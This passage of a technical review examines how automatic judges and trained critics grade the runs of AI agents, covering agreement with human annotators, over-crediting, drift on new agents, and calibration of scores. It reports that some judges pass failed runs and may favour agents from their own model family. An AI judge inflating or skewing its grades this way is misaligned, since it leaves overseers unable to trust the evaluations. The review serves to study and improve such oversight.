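A study of phone agents provides a better test, because the researchers measured agreement between people and tried many judges on the same runs. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 runs by four agents on 289 tasks. The tasks came from six existing benchmarks and involved 59 Android apps. Nine graduate students labeled the runs, and each run received two to four independent labels. The students discussed disagreements until they settled on a verdict, and judged 492 runs successful and 439 failed.

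Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of runs on average. If each annotator called about 53% of runs successful, as in the final labels, κ would be about 0.77.

Wang, Gu and colleagues then combined six judging methods with five general models to make 30 prompted judges. Five methods came from earlier benchmarks. The sixth was a simple one of their own, which shows the model up to 48 screenshots in order and asks for a verdict. They also tested WebJudge with GPT-5-mini and with the released WebJudge-7B model. The table shows a selection, with the error rates and κ calculated from the published percentages.

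| Judge | Accuracy | κ | Failed runs passed | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method, Gemini 3 Flash (best of the 30) | 90.9% | 0.82 | 15% | 4% |
| WebJudge method, GPT-5-mini | 87.6% | 0.75 | 8% | 16% |
| Simple method, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.7% | 0.71 | 22% | 7% |
| Final-screen method, GPT-5-mini (worst of the 30) | 76.4% | 0.54 | 7% | 38% |
| WebJudge-7B | 76.3% | 0.52 | 42% | 7% |

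The best prompted judge is probably close to a single annotator in accuracy, and perhaps slightly worse. It matches the settled labels 90.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 88.7% to 92.9%). Individual annotators agree with each other 88.4% of the time, but mistakes by either one lower that rate. If those mistakes were independent, each annotator would match the correct label about 94% of the time.

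WebJudge-7B scored below all 30 prompted judges, though only a tenth of a point below the worst. Its errors would be more harmful in many uses, because it passed more than two fifths of the failed runs, while the worst prompted judge passed few failed runs but rejected many good ones. On the web runs of Xue and colleagues, the version with WebJudge-7B had passed only 7% of failures.

The difference has several possible causes. WebJudge-7B was trained on web pages, and Wang, Gu and colleagues ran it with its original prompts, written for the web. They don't specify whether a larger model still gave the verdict. If the small model did all three steps, it did two that it wasn't trained for. The WebJudge method itself is unlikely to be the main problem, since it reached 87.6% with GPT-5-mini and prompts reworded for phones. The result is little evidence of how well a small critic could do if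 trained on phone runs, but it does show that the 87.0% on the web depended on more than the released model.

Comparing agents may require less agreement on individual runs, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Wang, Gu and colleagues calculated success rates for 24 combinations of agent and benchmark. The best judge ranked these combinations almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.97, and its estimates of their success rates were off by 6.4 percentage points on average. Across the 30 judges, those with higher balanced accuracy tended to produce more human-like rankings (a correlation of 0.87). Precision had no relation to how human-like the rankings were, probably because a judge can achieve high precision by rejecting most runs, including many good ones. A judge that is good enough to rank agents may still be wrong too often to rely on when deciding whether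 to accept a particular run.

### CUAVerifierBench: blind and informed verdicts

The strongest claim that an automatic judge has matched people comes from Rosset and colleagues, who built CUAVerifierBench to test their Universal Verifier. The verifier is a large system that prompts GPT-5.2, and a typical run with 47 screenshots took 65 language model calls.

For one part of the benchmark, an outside company's annotators labelled 106 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent, on Online-Mind2Web tasks. Two annotators judged each run in two stages. In the blind stage, they saw the task, the run and the rubric without scores, and gave their verdicts. In the informed stage, they saw the verifier's verdict and rubric scores, and said whether they agreed.

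Rosset and colleagues report a κ of 0.58 between the verifier and the human outcome labels, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. They conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. However, the 0.58 is based on labels the annotators gave in the informed stage, after seeing the verifier's answer, and the results differ considerably between the two labeling stages.

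| Outcome verdicts | Blind stage | Informed stage |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, raw agreement | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Two annotators, κ | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Verifier and human label, raw agreement | 79% | 91% |
| Verifier and human label, κ | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Failed runs the verifier passed | 5% | 4% |
| Successful runs the verifier rejected | 62% | 35% |

The 0.58 is an average over three runs of the verifier, which probably explains why it differs from the 0.63 in the table. The fairest comparison is in the blind column, where the verifier's κ of 0.39 is well below the annotators' 0.57. Raw agreement is almost the same in both cases, so it doesn't show this gap. The verifier approved only about one agent run in seven, so it would agree with about 66% of the labels by chance alone.

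The verifier did better on process labels, where its κ with the blind labels was 0.43. The two annotators' κ with each other was 0.45 when they gave a yes or no, and 0.36 when the researchers converted their rubric scores to a yes or no at a threshold of 0.8. The human label came from these scores, so 0.36 is probably the better comparison. The verifier matched the annotators here mainly because they agreed less with each other. They also used the verifier's rubric, which may have brought their judgements closer to its scores.

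After seeing the verifier's reasoning, annotators changed 34 of their outcome verdicts, or 16.6%. They changed 31 from success to failure and 2 from failure to success, in each case to agree with the verifier. The other change went against the verifier. The published error rates imply that the share of runs with a "success" label fell from over a quarter to about a sixth.

Some of these changes clearly corrected oversights. One annotator approved a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the agent had set the right filters, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car still visible in the results. In another run, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. The same annotator described passing a run about parcel drop-off points because the listed services sounded plausible, although no screenshot showed them. Anyone can check these faults against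 the record, so annotators who agreed with the verifier about them weren't necessarily just deferring to it.

But the experiment can't show how many changes were of this kind. A person who has just read a detailed argument for failure may accept it without checking, especially when the next question is whether they agree. If the verifier had only helped annotators see the facts, their agreement with each other might have risen a lot. Raw agreement rose by only three points, and κ fell slightly, partly because successes had become rarer. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some annotators a deliberately wrong verdict with a convincing argument, and asking others to look again without any verdict. If many people accepted the wrong verdicts, informed labels would be a poor test of the verifier.

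Informed labels also put other judges at a disadvantage, because the annotators had moved towards the Universal Verifier's verdicts and not those of its competitors. On these labels, WebJudge with o4-mini had a κ of 0.26 and passed 40% of the failed runs, although it had done much better on the labels that Xue and colleagues collected for other agents on the same benchmark. The other 140 runs in CUAVerifierBench don't solve the problem, because the verifier's developer had used them to improve the prompts over 32 experiments. The verifier's κ on those runs was 0.64.

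Parity with human reviewers on one set of runs doesn't guarantee parity on another. According to Rosset and colleagues, the older GPT-4V judge of the WebVoyager benchmark had a κ of 0.70 on 300 tasks, which matched the agreement between the benchmark's annotators. A GPT-4o version of the same judge had a κ of 0.31 and 0.13 on the two parts of CUAVerifierBench. The model, the agent and the labels all differed, so the drop has no single explanation.

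### Over-crediting

A judge can agree with people on most runs and still overrate agents. In *WebRetriever*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested NavEval, a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. NavEval reads the agent's actions, the final screenshot and the requests that the browser sent to the website. The requests can show exactly which search terms and filters the agent used, even when the page doesn't. NavEval agreed with people on 91.2% of runs on average, compared with 81.0% for WebJudge using the same Claude model.

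NavEval gave all six agents higher success rates than human reviewers did. On basic navigation tasks, the agents' average success rate was 23.6% under NavEval's grading and 21.1% under the reviewers'. When the agents were given written instructions for the websites, the averages were 32.3% and 29.2%. In both cases, NavEval counted about a tenth more successes than the reviewers did.

This matters most for weak agents. People judged that SeeAct completed only 9.2% of the basic tasks, so a judge that rejected every run would have agreed with them 90.8% of the time. NavEval's agreement for SeeAct was 92.2%. If that rate holds for the basic tasks, NavEval passed 113 of every 1,000 runs, and about 50 of those, more than four in ten, had failed. The same level of agreement is much more meaningful for the strongest agent, which succeeded on 37% of tasks, because rejecting every run would have matched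 people's judgments only 63% of the time.

Dong, Fu and colleagues also report 97.0% agreement for NavEval on Online-Mind2Web, ten points above WebJudge-7B. Their figures for WebJudge-7B are identical to those Xue and colleagues published in 2025, so the two judges may not have graded the same runs. Dong, Fu and colleagues also do not say in their main results how often their annotators agreed with each other. In CUAVerifierBench, two people agreed on only about 80% of the Online-Mind2Web runs, so NavEval's 97% cannot count as better than human without a measure of human agreement on the runs it graded.

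Prompted judges can be too strict as well as too generous. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked for phone runs on which at least four of the five existing judging methods were wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such runs were successes that the judges had rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of the 78 were failures that the judges had passed. The choice of model therefore affects both the number of errors and their direction.

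Many of the wrongly passed runs looked successful on the screen. One user asked for the nearest parking lot, and the agent opened a parking lot without checking whether it was the nearest. In another run, the agent typed the right text into a note with the right name but never saved it. Among the 71 failures that judges using Qwen passed, the most common problems were missed conditions and partly completed tasks, with 27 of each.

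The wrongly rejected runs often had the opposite problem. The agent had succeeded, but the final screen didn't show it. One agent created the requested folder and then moved to a different screen, and the judges treated that final screen as evidence of failure. In a third kind of case, judges and people disagreed about what the task required. An agent told to "start chatting" opened a new conversation, which the benchmark counted as success, but the judges required a sent message.

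Over-crediting can distort a whole benchmark. Fara-7B's success rate on WebVoyager was 74.6% according to the benchmark's own judge, but 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier, on the same runs. Rosset and colleagues treat their verifier as the reference, which probably overstates the judge's error. In their other test, the verifier rejected most of the runs that blind annotators had passed, so the true rate is likely between the two.

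### Judges that can inspect the environment

A judge that can run commands, read files or query applications does not have to rely on what the agent displayed. It could, for example, open the notes app to check whether the agent had saved the note. *AJ-Bench*, which Wang, Gu and colleagues cite as a 2026 benchmark for such judges, covers search, data systems and desktop tasks.

*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much inspection helps. Its desktop agent includes a verifier that checks each claim of progress. In one run, the agent seemed to have exported an image from a document, but the verifier found no image file on the disk and kept the step open. The agent then extracted the image another way, and the verifier accepted the step once the file existed.

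The researchers compared this verifier with one that saw only screenshots, on 354 runs by an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B. They scored both against the benchmark's automatic check, so the test doesn't measure agreement with people. Inspecting the environment raised recall on successful runs from 67% to 81%, while precision stayed at a little over 70%. In this test, inspection therefore helped the verifier recognise good work that the final screen didn't show, but did little to make its approvals more reliable.

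Wu, Zhu and colleagues also reviewed 100 intermediate steps on which the two verifiers disagreed. The verifier with access to the environment was right in 63 cases and the screenshot-only verifier in 31, with 6 unclear. Some mistakes by the verifier with access came from out-of-date checks, or from checks only loosely related to the request, such as confirming a file's name when its contents could be wrong. Inspecting the environment is also less useful when success depends on appearance, as with the layout of a slide or an edited photograph.

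A small critic with access to the environment might need less judgement, since it can run a command to check whether a file exists. But it would also have to choose the right command. The published test used a 27-billion-parameter model with ready-made checks for each application, so it isn't evidence that a much smaller model could do the same.

### Small critics working alone

Of the small models here, only WebJudge-7B has a published result on runs where the researchers also measured agreement between people. Its κ on the phone runs was about 0.52, compared with roughly 0.77 between annotators. That is well short of human agreement, and the score may reflect WebJudge-7B paired with a larger model that gave the verdict.

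Qwen3.5-27B, a somewhat larger model, has done better without any training as a judge. Wu, Zhu and colleagues had it grade web runs with prompts based on WebJudge, and checked 150 of its verdicts against human labels. It agreed on 129, or 86%. It was slightly strict, passing 7 failed runs and rejecting 14 successful ones, which is preferable when the aim is to avoid inflated success rates. If about half of the runs succeeded, as in the main results for this benchmark, its κ was about 0.72.

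That is close to the figures for much larger judges on Online-Mind2Web. But with only 150 runs, the true agreement could easily be anywhere from 80% to 91%, and the researchers don't report how often two people agreed with each other. The model also has 27 billion parameters, which is borderline for a small critic.

The same model powered some of the agents it graded, which could have biased its grades in their favour. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested for this bias on phone runs. They measured how often each judge marked failed runs as successes, relative to the other judges, and compared the results for agents from the judge's own model family with those for other agents. The Qwen judges were harsher on their own family by 8.8 percentage points. The GPT-5-mini judges showed no clear difference overall, though with the simple method they were 11 points more lenient towards the GPT-5-mini agent.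 Judges may therefore favour their own model family in some cases, but not as a general rule.

No one has published a comparable test for most trained critics. SWE-Critix agrees with unit tests at a κ of 0.50, but this doesn't show whether a programmer reading the same runs would agree with the tests more often or less. The OpenHands critic predicts whether users will keep the agent's code, and a person might also find that hard to predict from the run alone. Both critics could be closer to human performance than their scores suggest, or further from it. Even large prompted models are still well behind people at recognising progress on single steps.

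No small critic working alone has yet matched people at grading whole runs in a test that measured both. Developers of phone critics could already run most of such a test, because Wang, Gu and colleagues have released their 931 runs with the final human labels. To tell whether a critic is as accurate as a single annotator, they would also need each annotator's verdicts from before the discussions, or new people to judge the runs.

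## Accuracy on unfamiliar agents and tasks

Developers change their agents often, so a critic may have to grade runs unlike those it learned from. The most common change is a new model, as when a coding agent moves from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5. A developer may also replace the program around the model, which supplies the tools and determines what the record contains. OpenHands, for example, doesn't expose the agent's reasoning, so a critic that relies on reading it would have less information. The task domain can change too, as with the phone runs on which WebJudge-7B did badly. Finally, moving from benchmarks to real use changes both the requests and the definition of success.

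### From benchmarks to real sessions

Wang and colleagues trained one critic only on benchmark runs, 4,238 of them from SWE-Gym, and it ranked real coding sessions no better than chance. Its AUC was 0.48 when success meant that the code was merged and 0.45 when it meant that the code survived. Its F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.70 looked respectable only because it called almost every session a success. About 75% of the sessions with a merge label had been merged, and 54% of those with a survival label counted as successes, so always answering "success" would have scored about the same.

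F1 also barely reflected improvement. A critic trained on real merge labels as well had an AUC of 0.64, but its F1 was only 0.01 higher.

The move to real use can't fully explain the benchmark-only critic's poor results, because it also did poorly on benchmarks. Its AUC on SWE-bench was 0.59. On tasks where some of eight attempts had succeeded and others had failed, it picked a successful attempt 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choice. It may have had too little training data, since Shum and colleagues found that critics trained on fewer than 5,000 runs often chose badly.

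But adding just any data would probably not have been enough. Another critic, trained on the same benchmark runs plus 4,266 real segments with survival labels, had an AUC 0.20 higher on real sessions (0.65) but only 0.03 higher on SWE-bench (0.62). The real sessions therefore seem to have taught it something specific to real use. They all came from one product, though, and Wang and colleagues warn that their critics may not work for other users or products.

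### A new underlying model

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a critic could choose well among runs by two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both models used the same program and tasks. The table shows how many percentage points more often each critic picked a successful attempt than random choice did, on tasks with both successes and failures.

| Critic's training | Sonnet 4.5, best of 4 | Opus 4.5, best of 4 | Both models together, best of 8 |
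|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Real sessions, success only | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Real sessions, success and rubrics (every line survives) | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Real sessions, success and rubrics (at least half survives) | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Real sessions, success and rubrics (raw survival score) | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

The success-only critic helped with Sonnet but did worse than random choice with Opus. All three versions trained on rubrics avoided most or all of that loss but helped less with Sonnet. Wang and colleagues conclude that rubrics steer a critic towards signs of failure that different models share.

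That is plausible, but the samples are small. No column covers more than 148 tasks, so the standard errors are about four points or more. The success-only critic's loss on Opus is therefore at most about two standard errors, and the rubric critics' gains on either model could be chance.

The last column probably reflects which model a critic prefers more than how well it judges individual attempts. The best rubric critic gained about 3 points when choosing among one model's attempts and 15.9 when choosing among both models' attempts, so most of the larger gain must come from choosing between the models. A critic could do that by recognising the stronger model's style and always preferring it. A preference for the weaker model would explain why the raw-score critic lost 12.3 points on the combined set despite doing no worse than random on each model separately.

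Shum and colleagues found that changing the model caused much less trouble. They trained some critics on runs by the Qwen3-Coder model that the critics would later grade, and others on runs by Claude Sonnet 4. Each critic then chose among 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task.

| Agent being graded | Single attempt | Critic trained on the agent's own runs | Critic trained on Claude's runs |
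|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 51.6% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | 67.0% | 71.0% | 70.6% |

Using another model's runs lowered the score by 0.4 points in each case, or two tasks out of 500. These critics were trained and graded on test results, while those in the Opus experiment had learned mainly from real sessions. A new model may therefore lower scores only slightly when training and grading define success the same way.

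### A new program or task domain

Little direct evidence shows how accurate critics are when only the agent program changes. Wang and colleagues, Hu and Chong, and Shum and colleagues all graded runs made with OpenHands. Rahman and colleagues trained their step critic, Scout, on runs from four programs, which may make it less dependent on any one format, but they did not test this on a program left out of training.

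*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes simple failure predictors that turn each coding run into a sequence of states. Its results give a rough idea of how much worse a predictor does on a collection of runs it wasn't trained on. On SWE-agent runs, the AUC was 0.780 after training on SWE-agent and 0.715 after training on SWE-smith. On SWE-smith runs, it was 0.681 after training on SWE-smith and 0.648 after training on SWE-agent. Collections can differ in several ways at once, so these losses can't be attributed to the agent program alone.

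Critics can keep some of their ability in a new domain. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a verifier trained on maths, reasoning, coding and web runs that outperformed an untrained baseline on embodied tasks, which were not in its training data. Rahman and colleagues used Scout, a critic trained on coding and terminal work, to choose among 16 attempts at biological data analysis. This raised the success rate from 50.1% to 53.2%, a much smaller gain than on terminal tasks.

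A critic's accuracy can also vary a lot within a familiar domain. SWE-Critix was right on 62% of runs from R2E-Gym, 78% from SWE-rebench and 82% from SWE-smith. Hu and Chong had trained it on all three collections, and the same model and program had produced all the runs. The shares of successful runs were also close, at 68%, 65% and 66%. Balanced accuracy was 60%, 78% and 76%, so by that measure SWE-rebench and SWE-smith were nearly equal and only R2E-Gym was much lower.

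Hu and Chong suggest that R2E-Gym supplied too little training data. But if its share of the training runs was similar to its 13% share of the test runs, the critic trained on about 16,000 R2E-Gym runs, which is not obviously too few. Faulty labels are another possible explanation. Shum and colleagues point out that R2E-Gym relies on model-written tests that nobody has rigorously validated. But they make the same criticism of SWE-smith, where the critic did best, so unreliable tests could explain the difference only if they were a bigger problem in R2E-Gym.

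### Why accuracy falls

Differences in success rates explain why the benchmark-only critic had a high F1 despite failing, but they don't explain why it failed, because AUC doesn't depend on success rates. They also can't explain the uneven SWE-Critix results.

A difference in what the labels measure better explains the failure on real sessions. In Wang and colleagues' data, SWE-bench runs in which the agent kept repeating a failed action passed their tests 20 percentage points less often than other runs. But real segments with such loops scored 6 points higher than others on the user-based label. A critic that had learned from tests to mark down loops would tend to rank these sessions in the wrong order. Misunderstanding the user's goal was associated with failure under both labels. The difference in labels doesn't explain the loss on Opus, because the same tests decided success for both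 Claude models.

Critics may also learn surface cues tied to a particular model, such as the typical length of its successful runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 9,374 coding runs that shows that length can be misleading. Among one agent's runs, the failures were longer, but when the researchers compared different agents on the same task, the relationship often reversed.

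*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) tests for this kind of shortcut. The researchers collected 3,492 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified and trained predictors to estimate, partway through a run, whether it would fail. Most of the predictors were simple text classifiers, and a few used a small language model. The researchers then paired failed runs with successful runs by different models on the same issue. A predictor that relies on the work itself should rate the failed run as riskier, whichever model produced it.

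The main text classifiers ranked 68 to 69% of pairs correctly when the generally weaker model had failed, but only 42% when the stronger model had failed. They had no labels showing which model was which, so they had apparently learned enough of each model's style to favour the stronger one.

Task difficulty can also produce a high AUC. Shi and Assunção scored each issue by how often 16 other models had failed it. This score reached an AUC of 0.92 without using the run, while the main classifiers reached 0.62 to 0.63. It did so well because 99.66% of the pairs used to compute the AUC compared runs on different issues. The score can't distinguish two attempts at the same issue, but those pairs hardly affect the AUC.

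Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues removed both shortcuts by comparing successful and failed attempts by the same agent at the same task. On these comparisons, the monitors they tested had an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run, but the signal became stronger later. A critic that reads the finished record should therefore do better, and results from Shum and colleagues suggest that it does. Their final critic, SWE-RM, raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's score from 51.6% to 62.0% by choosing among the model's attempts at each task, and neither task difficulty nor the model's identity could have helped it choose.

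To tell these explanations apart, researchers could have several agents attempt the same tasks many times and give every run both a test label and a label based on users' decisions. They would then calculate AUC separately for each agent on each task, so that differences in success rate, task difficulty and model identity couldn't affect it. If AUC fell for a new agent under the same type of label, the critic had probably relied on cues specific to the old agent. If AUC stayed the same across agents but fell when the researchers switched from one type of label to the other on the same runs, the labels would be the cause.

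Some of the material already exists. The three main collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed contain about 154,000 runs with repeated attempts, but these are benchmark runs, so no users accepted or rejected the work.

### Agents stronger than those in the training data

A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to detect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports that a verifier without access to reference answers at first rejected 68% of wrong responses, but only 17% when a stronger model generated them. These figures are for model responses rather than full agent runs.

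Overall accuracy can rise even when a critic gets worse at catching failures. Suppose a critic recognises 90% of any agent's successes. If it catches 68% of failures by an agent that succeeds half the time, it is right on 79% of runs. If it catches only 17% of failures by an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, it is right on 83%.

Older critics can also stop being useful for choosing among attempts. Shum and colleagues tested the 2024 SWE-Gym critic on the newer Qwen3-Coder agents. The attempts it selected from 32 succeeded on 51.2% of tasks for Flash and 65.4% for Max, slightly less often than a single attempt by the same agent. Its AUC was 0.78 for Flash and 0.75 for Max, but the AUC covers runs on many tasks, so it may largely reflect differences in task difficulty. Run length may also have hurt selection, because most of the new runs were too long for critics of that generation.

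Scout is a more encouraging example. Rahman and colleagues trained it on runs by models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, then used it to choose among attempts from a later collection. On SWE-bench Verified, 78.0% of the chosen attempts succeeded, compared with 75.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 alone. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, 90.2% succeeded, compared with 81.8%, a difference of seven or eight tasks out of 89. Scout's training runs came from the same two families of benchmarks, so these results are better evidence of its accuracy on new models than on new tasks.

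The attempts came from the *LLM-as-a-Verifier* project (2026), which uses a general model as the verifier without training it for the job. That verifier reached 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified, practically the same as Scout. A single attempt there succeeded 76.1% of the time on average, and a perfect selector would have reached 84.4%. If both methods chose from the same attempts, each captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

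As agents improve, even a well-trained critic may have more trouble telling their failed attempts from their successful ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the signs separating the two were stronger for weaker agents.

### Retraining as agents change

A critic can become outdated during a single experiment as the agent it grades trains. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with critics that write feedback rather than verdicts. The agent attempts a task, the critic diagnoses the problem, and the agent tries again. The critic is rewarded for how much the second attempt improves. The researchers sorted failed runs from early, middle and late training by cause and found that the common causes changed, so the agent wasn't just making fewer of the same mistakes.

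They then froze the critic while the agent continued to learn. The table shows the scores of the 4-billion-parameter agent.

| Environment | No critic | Frozen critic | Critic trained alongside agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| DeepSearch (search questions) | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

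In two environments, the frozen critic was worse than no critic. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, this happened only in SciWorld. The experiment may exaggerate the effect of outdated feedback. If the researchers froze the critic from the start, as their description suggests, it had never learned to give useful feedback. Freezing a trained critic halfway through would better test how quickly a critic goes out of date.

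*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a similar approach for text generation, but alternates between training the critic and training the writer. The writer stays fixed while the critic learns from the writer's current work, and then the improved critic is used to update the writer. Both methods need rewards or preferences at every round, so they are harder to apply to a product where few runs have a reliable outcome.

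A developer who only wants verdicts can instead add runs from the new agent to the old training data. When Shum and colleagues trained on runs by both Claude and the agent being graded, the AUC was about 0.02 higher than with either kind alone. The mixture did not consistently improve selection. Compared with training on only the agent's own runs, it raised the solve rate by one point for Flash and lowered it by 0.8 points for Max.

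Wang and colleagues recommend watching for changes in the distribution of a critic's scores to notice when it needs retraining. Higher scores after an upgrade could mean that the agent has improved or that the critic now misses more failures. Even a critic that still ranks runs well may no longer give accurate probabilities. Checking for either problem requires newly labeled runs, and more of them when the agent rarely fails. Estimating the share of failures a critic catches to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 failed runs, which means labeling about 1,000 runs if the agent succeeds 90% of the time.

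## Calibration and decision thresholds

Different uses of a critic's score depend on different properties. Picking the best of several attempts only requires the critic to rank successful runs above failed ones. Deciding how far to trust a single run requires the score to be an accurate probability that the run succeeded. A yes-or-no verdict also requires a cut-off in the right place.

A critic can rank runs perfectly even when its scores are poorly calibrated and its cut-off is badly chosen. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) describes a hypothetical critic whose score estimates the chance of failure. The critic gives every failed run 0.40 and every successful run 0.10. The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1, but the scores are poor probability estimates because every run scored 0.40 fails. The usual cut-off of 0.50 would flag no runs, while a cut-off of 0.30 would flag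 every failed run and no successful ones.

### Measuring calibration

A critic is calibrated if its scores match the success rates of the runs that receive them. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, gives the standard definition:

P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p

Y is 1 if the run succeeds, and p̂ is the critic's score. Of all the runs with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% should succeed. Few runs share exactly the same score, so researchers group similar scores into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and success rate, weighted by the number of runs in each bin:

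ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |success rate in bin b − mean score in bin b|

Suppose a critic grades 1,000 runs and its scores fall into three groups.

| Score | Runs | Successes | Success rate | Gap | Share of runs × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 320 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 90 | 30% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

This critic has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07 and is too confident at both ends of the scale. Its average score, 0.60, is close to the overall success rate of 59%, so a developer who compared only the averages would miss both errors.

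A low ECE doesn't make a critic useful. One that gave all 1,000 runs a score of 0.59 would have an ECE of zero and couldn't tell any run from another. The Brier score is sensitive to both problems. It is the average squared difference between the score p and the outcome y, which is 1 or 0:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The critic in the table has a Brier score of 0.206, where lower is better, and the one that always answers 0.59 has 0.242. Recalibrating the first critic's three scores to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 would lower its Brier score only to 0.199. Most of its Brier score comes from giving the same score to both successes and failures, which no recalibration can fix.

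Small samples inflate measured ECE. If 100 runs are spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated critic will have a measured ECE of about 0.1 by chance, and with 1,000 runs it will still be about 0.03. Measured ECE also depends on the number of bins, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

### Repairing the scores

A developer with some labelled runs can correct the scores without retraining the critic. Temperature scaling converts a score to log-odds, divides by a constant T and converts back:

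p′ = σ(ln[p / (1 − p)] / T), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The developer chooses the T that makes the labelled outcomes most probable. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. In the example with 1,000 runs, a T of 1.6 turns the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 into 0.80, 0.56 and 0.30, and cuts the ECE from 0.07 to about 0.013.

Platt scaling fits two constants, a and b:

p′ = σ(a · ln[p / (1 − p)] + b)

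Temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5, so the 0.40 from Saha's imaginary critic would stay below a cut-off of 0.50 at any temperature. Platt scaling can move scores across 0.5 because it adds a constant. With a = 4 and b = 5.2, it turns 0.40 and 0.10 into 0.97 and 0.03. Neither method changes the order of the runs (as long as a is positive), so the AUC stays the same.

The best evidence on how many labels this takes comes from other kinds of text. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) had a classifier sort messages into 77 kinds of request. It was right 79.5% of the time, but its confidence averaged 88.1%. Fitting a temperature on 50 labels cut the median ECE on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and using 400 labels cut it to 0.058. More labels soon stop helping because there is only one constant to estimate. Much of the remaining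 ECE probably comes from chance and from errors that one temperature can't correct.

Some developers will have far more labels than that. In *Beyond Ranking*, Lin (2026) fitted a two-constant score correction on 2,257 labelled search results. In a second test set, only 66% of the results with uncorrected scores above 0.9 were relevant. The correction removed much of the error there too, although Lin had fitted it on the first set.

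Fifty labelled runs may be enough to fit a temperature for an agent that fails fairly often. For an agent that fails only 10% of the time, 50 runs will contain about five failures, which is very little data for the fit. Checking the calibration takes more labels than fitting the temperature. A developer needs about 100 runs with a score of 0.9 to confirm, to within about six percentage points, that such runs succeed 90% of the time.

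### Calibration on a new agent

Molas argues that calibration depends on the data as much as on the model. Two companies could send the same email to the same spam filter and get the same score, though one of them receives far more spam. An improving agent causes the same difficulty for a critic. If the critic's scores for successful runs and for failed runs stay as they were and only the mix changes, the correction is

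new odds = old odds × (new odds of success / old odds of success)

where the odds are p / (1 − p). Suppose a critic is calibrated for an agent that succeeds half the time, and the agent improves to 80%. The odds of success rise from 1 to 4. A score of 0.6, which is odds of 1.5, should now be odds of 6, or 0.86. The developer needs only the new success rate for this, but the assumption behind it may fail, since a better agent's mistakes can look different.

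Direct calibration studies of models that grade agent runs are rare. The most thorough, Cao's *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026), covers 4,989 runs by ten agents on the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its predictor, a set of decision trees rather than a language model, uses features of an unfinished run and predicts success or failure once its estimated probability of either reaches 0.95. Cao trained it without runs from the agent used for testing, then measured the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

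Most of these gaps differed little between unseen agents. When the same predictor graded two unseen agents, the median difference between their gaps was 0.018 for predictions of success and 0.039 for predictions of failure. But predictions of success for GPT-5 mini were too confident by 0.14, and predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were too confident by 0.11. An error of 0.14 would mean that runs with a stated 97% chance of success succeeded only 83% of the time. Both sets of predictions were still too confident when Cao allowed for the agents' different success rates, changed the set of training agents or moved the threshold.

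Cao could not reproduce the pattern on a second benchmark, where the predictor's confidence was never high enough to predict success for GPT-5 mini. Still, a developer who checked calibration on eight of these agents could easily have concluded that a cut-off of 0.95 was safe for any agent. Nobody has shown whether critics built on language models have the same isolated failures.

### Decision models

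Since September 2026, several companies have sold models whose main output is a probability. Gruber (2026), in *Decision Models as Rerankers*, describes these decision models as built to answer yes or no, pick from a list of options or give a score, with a probability for each answer. They write no text and typically cost 1 to 10 cents per million input tokens. By late November, Gruber could test 19 of them from 12 vendors.

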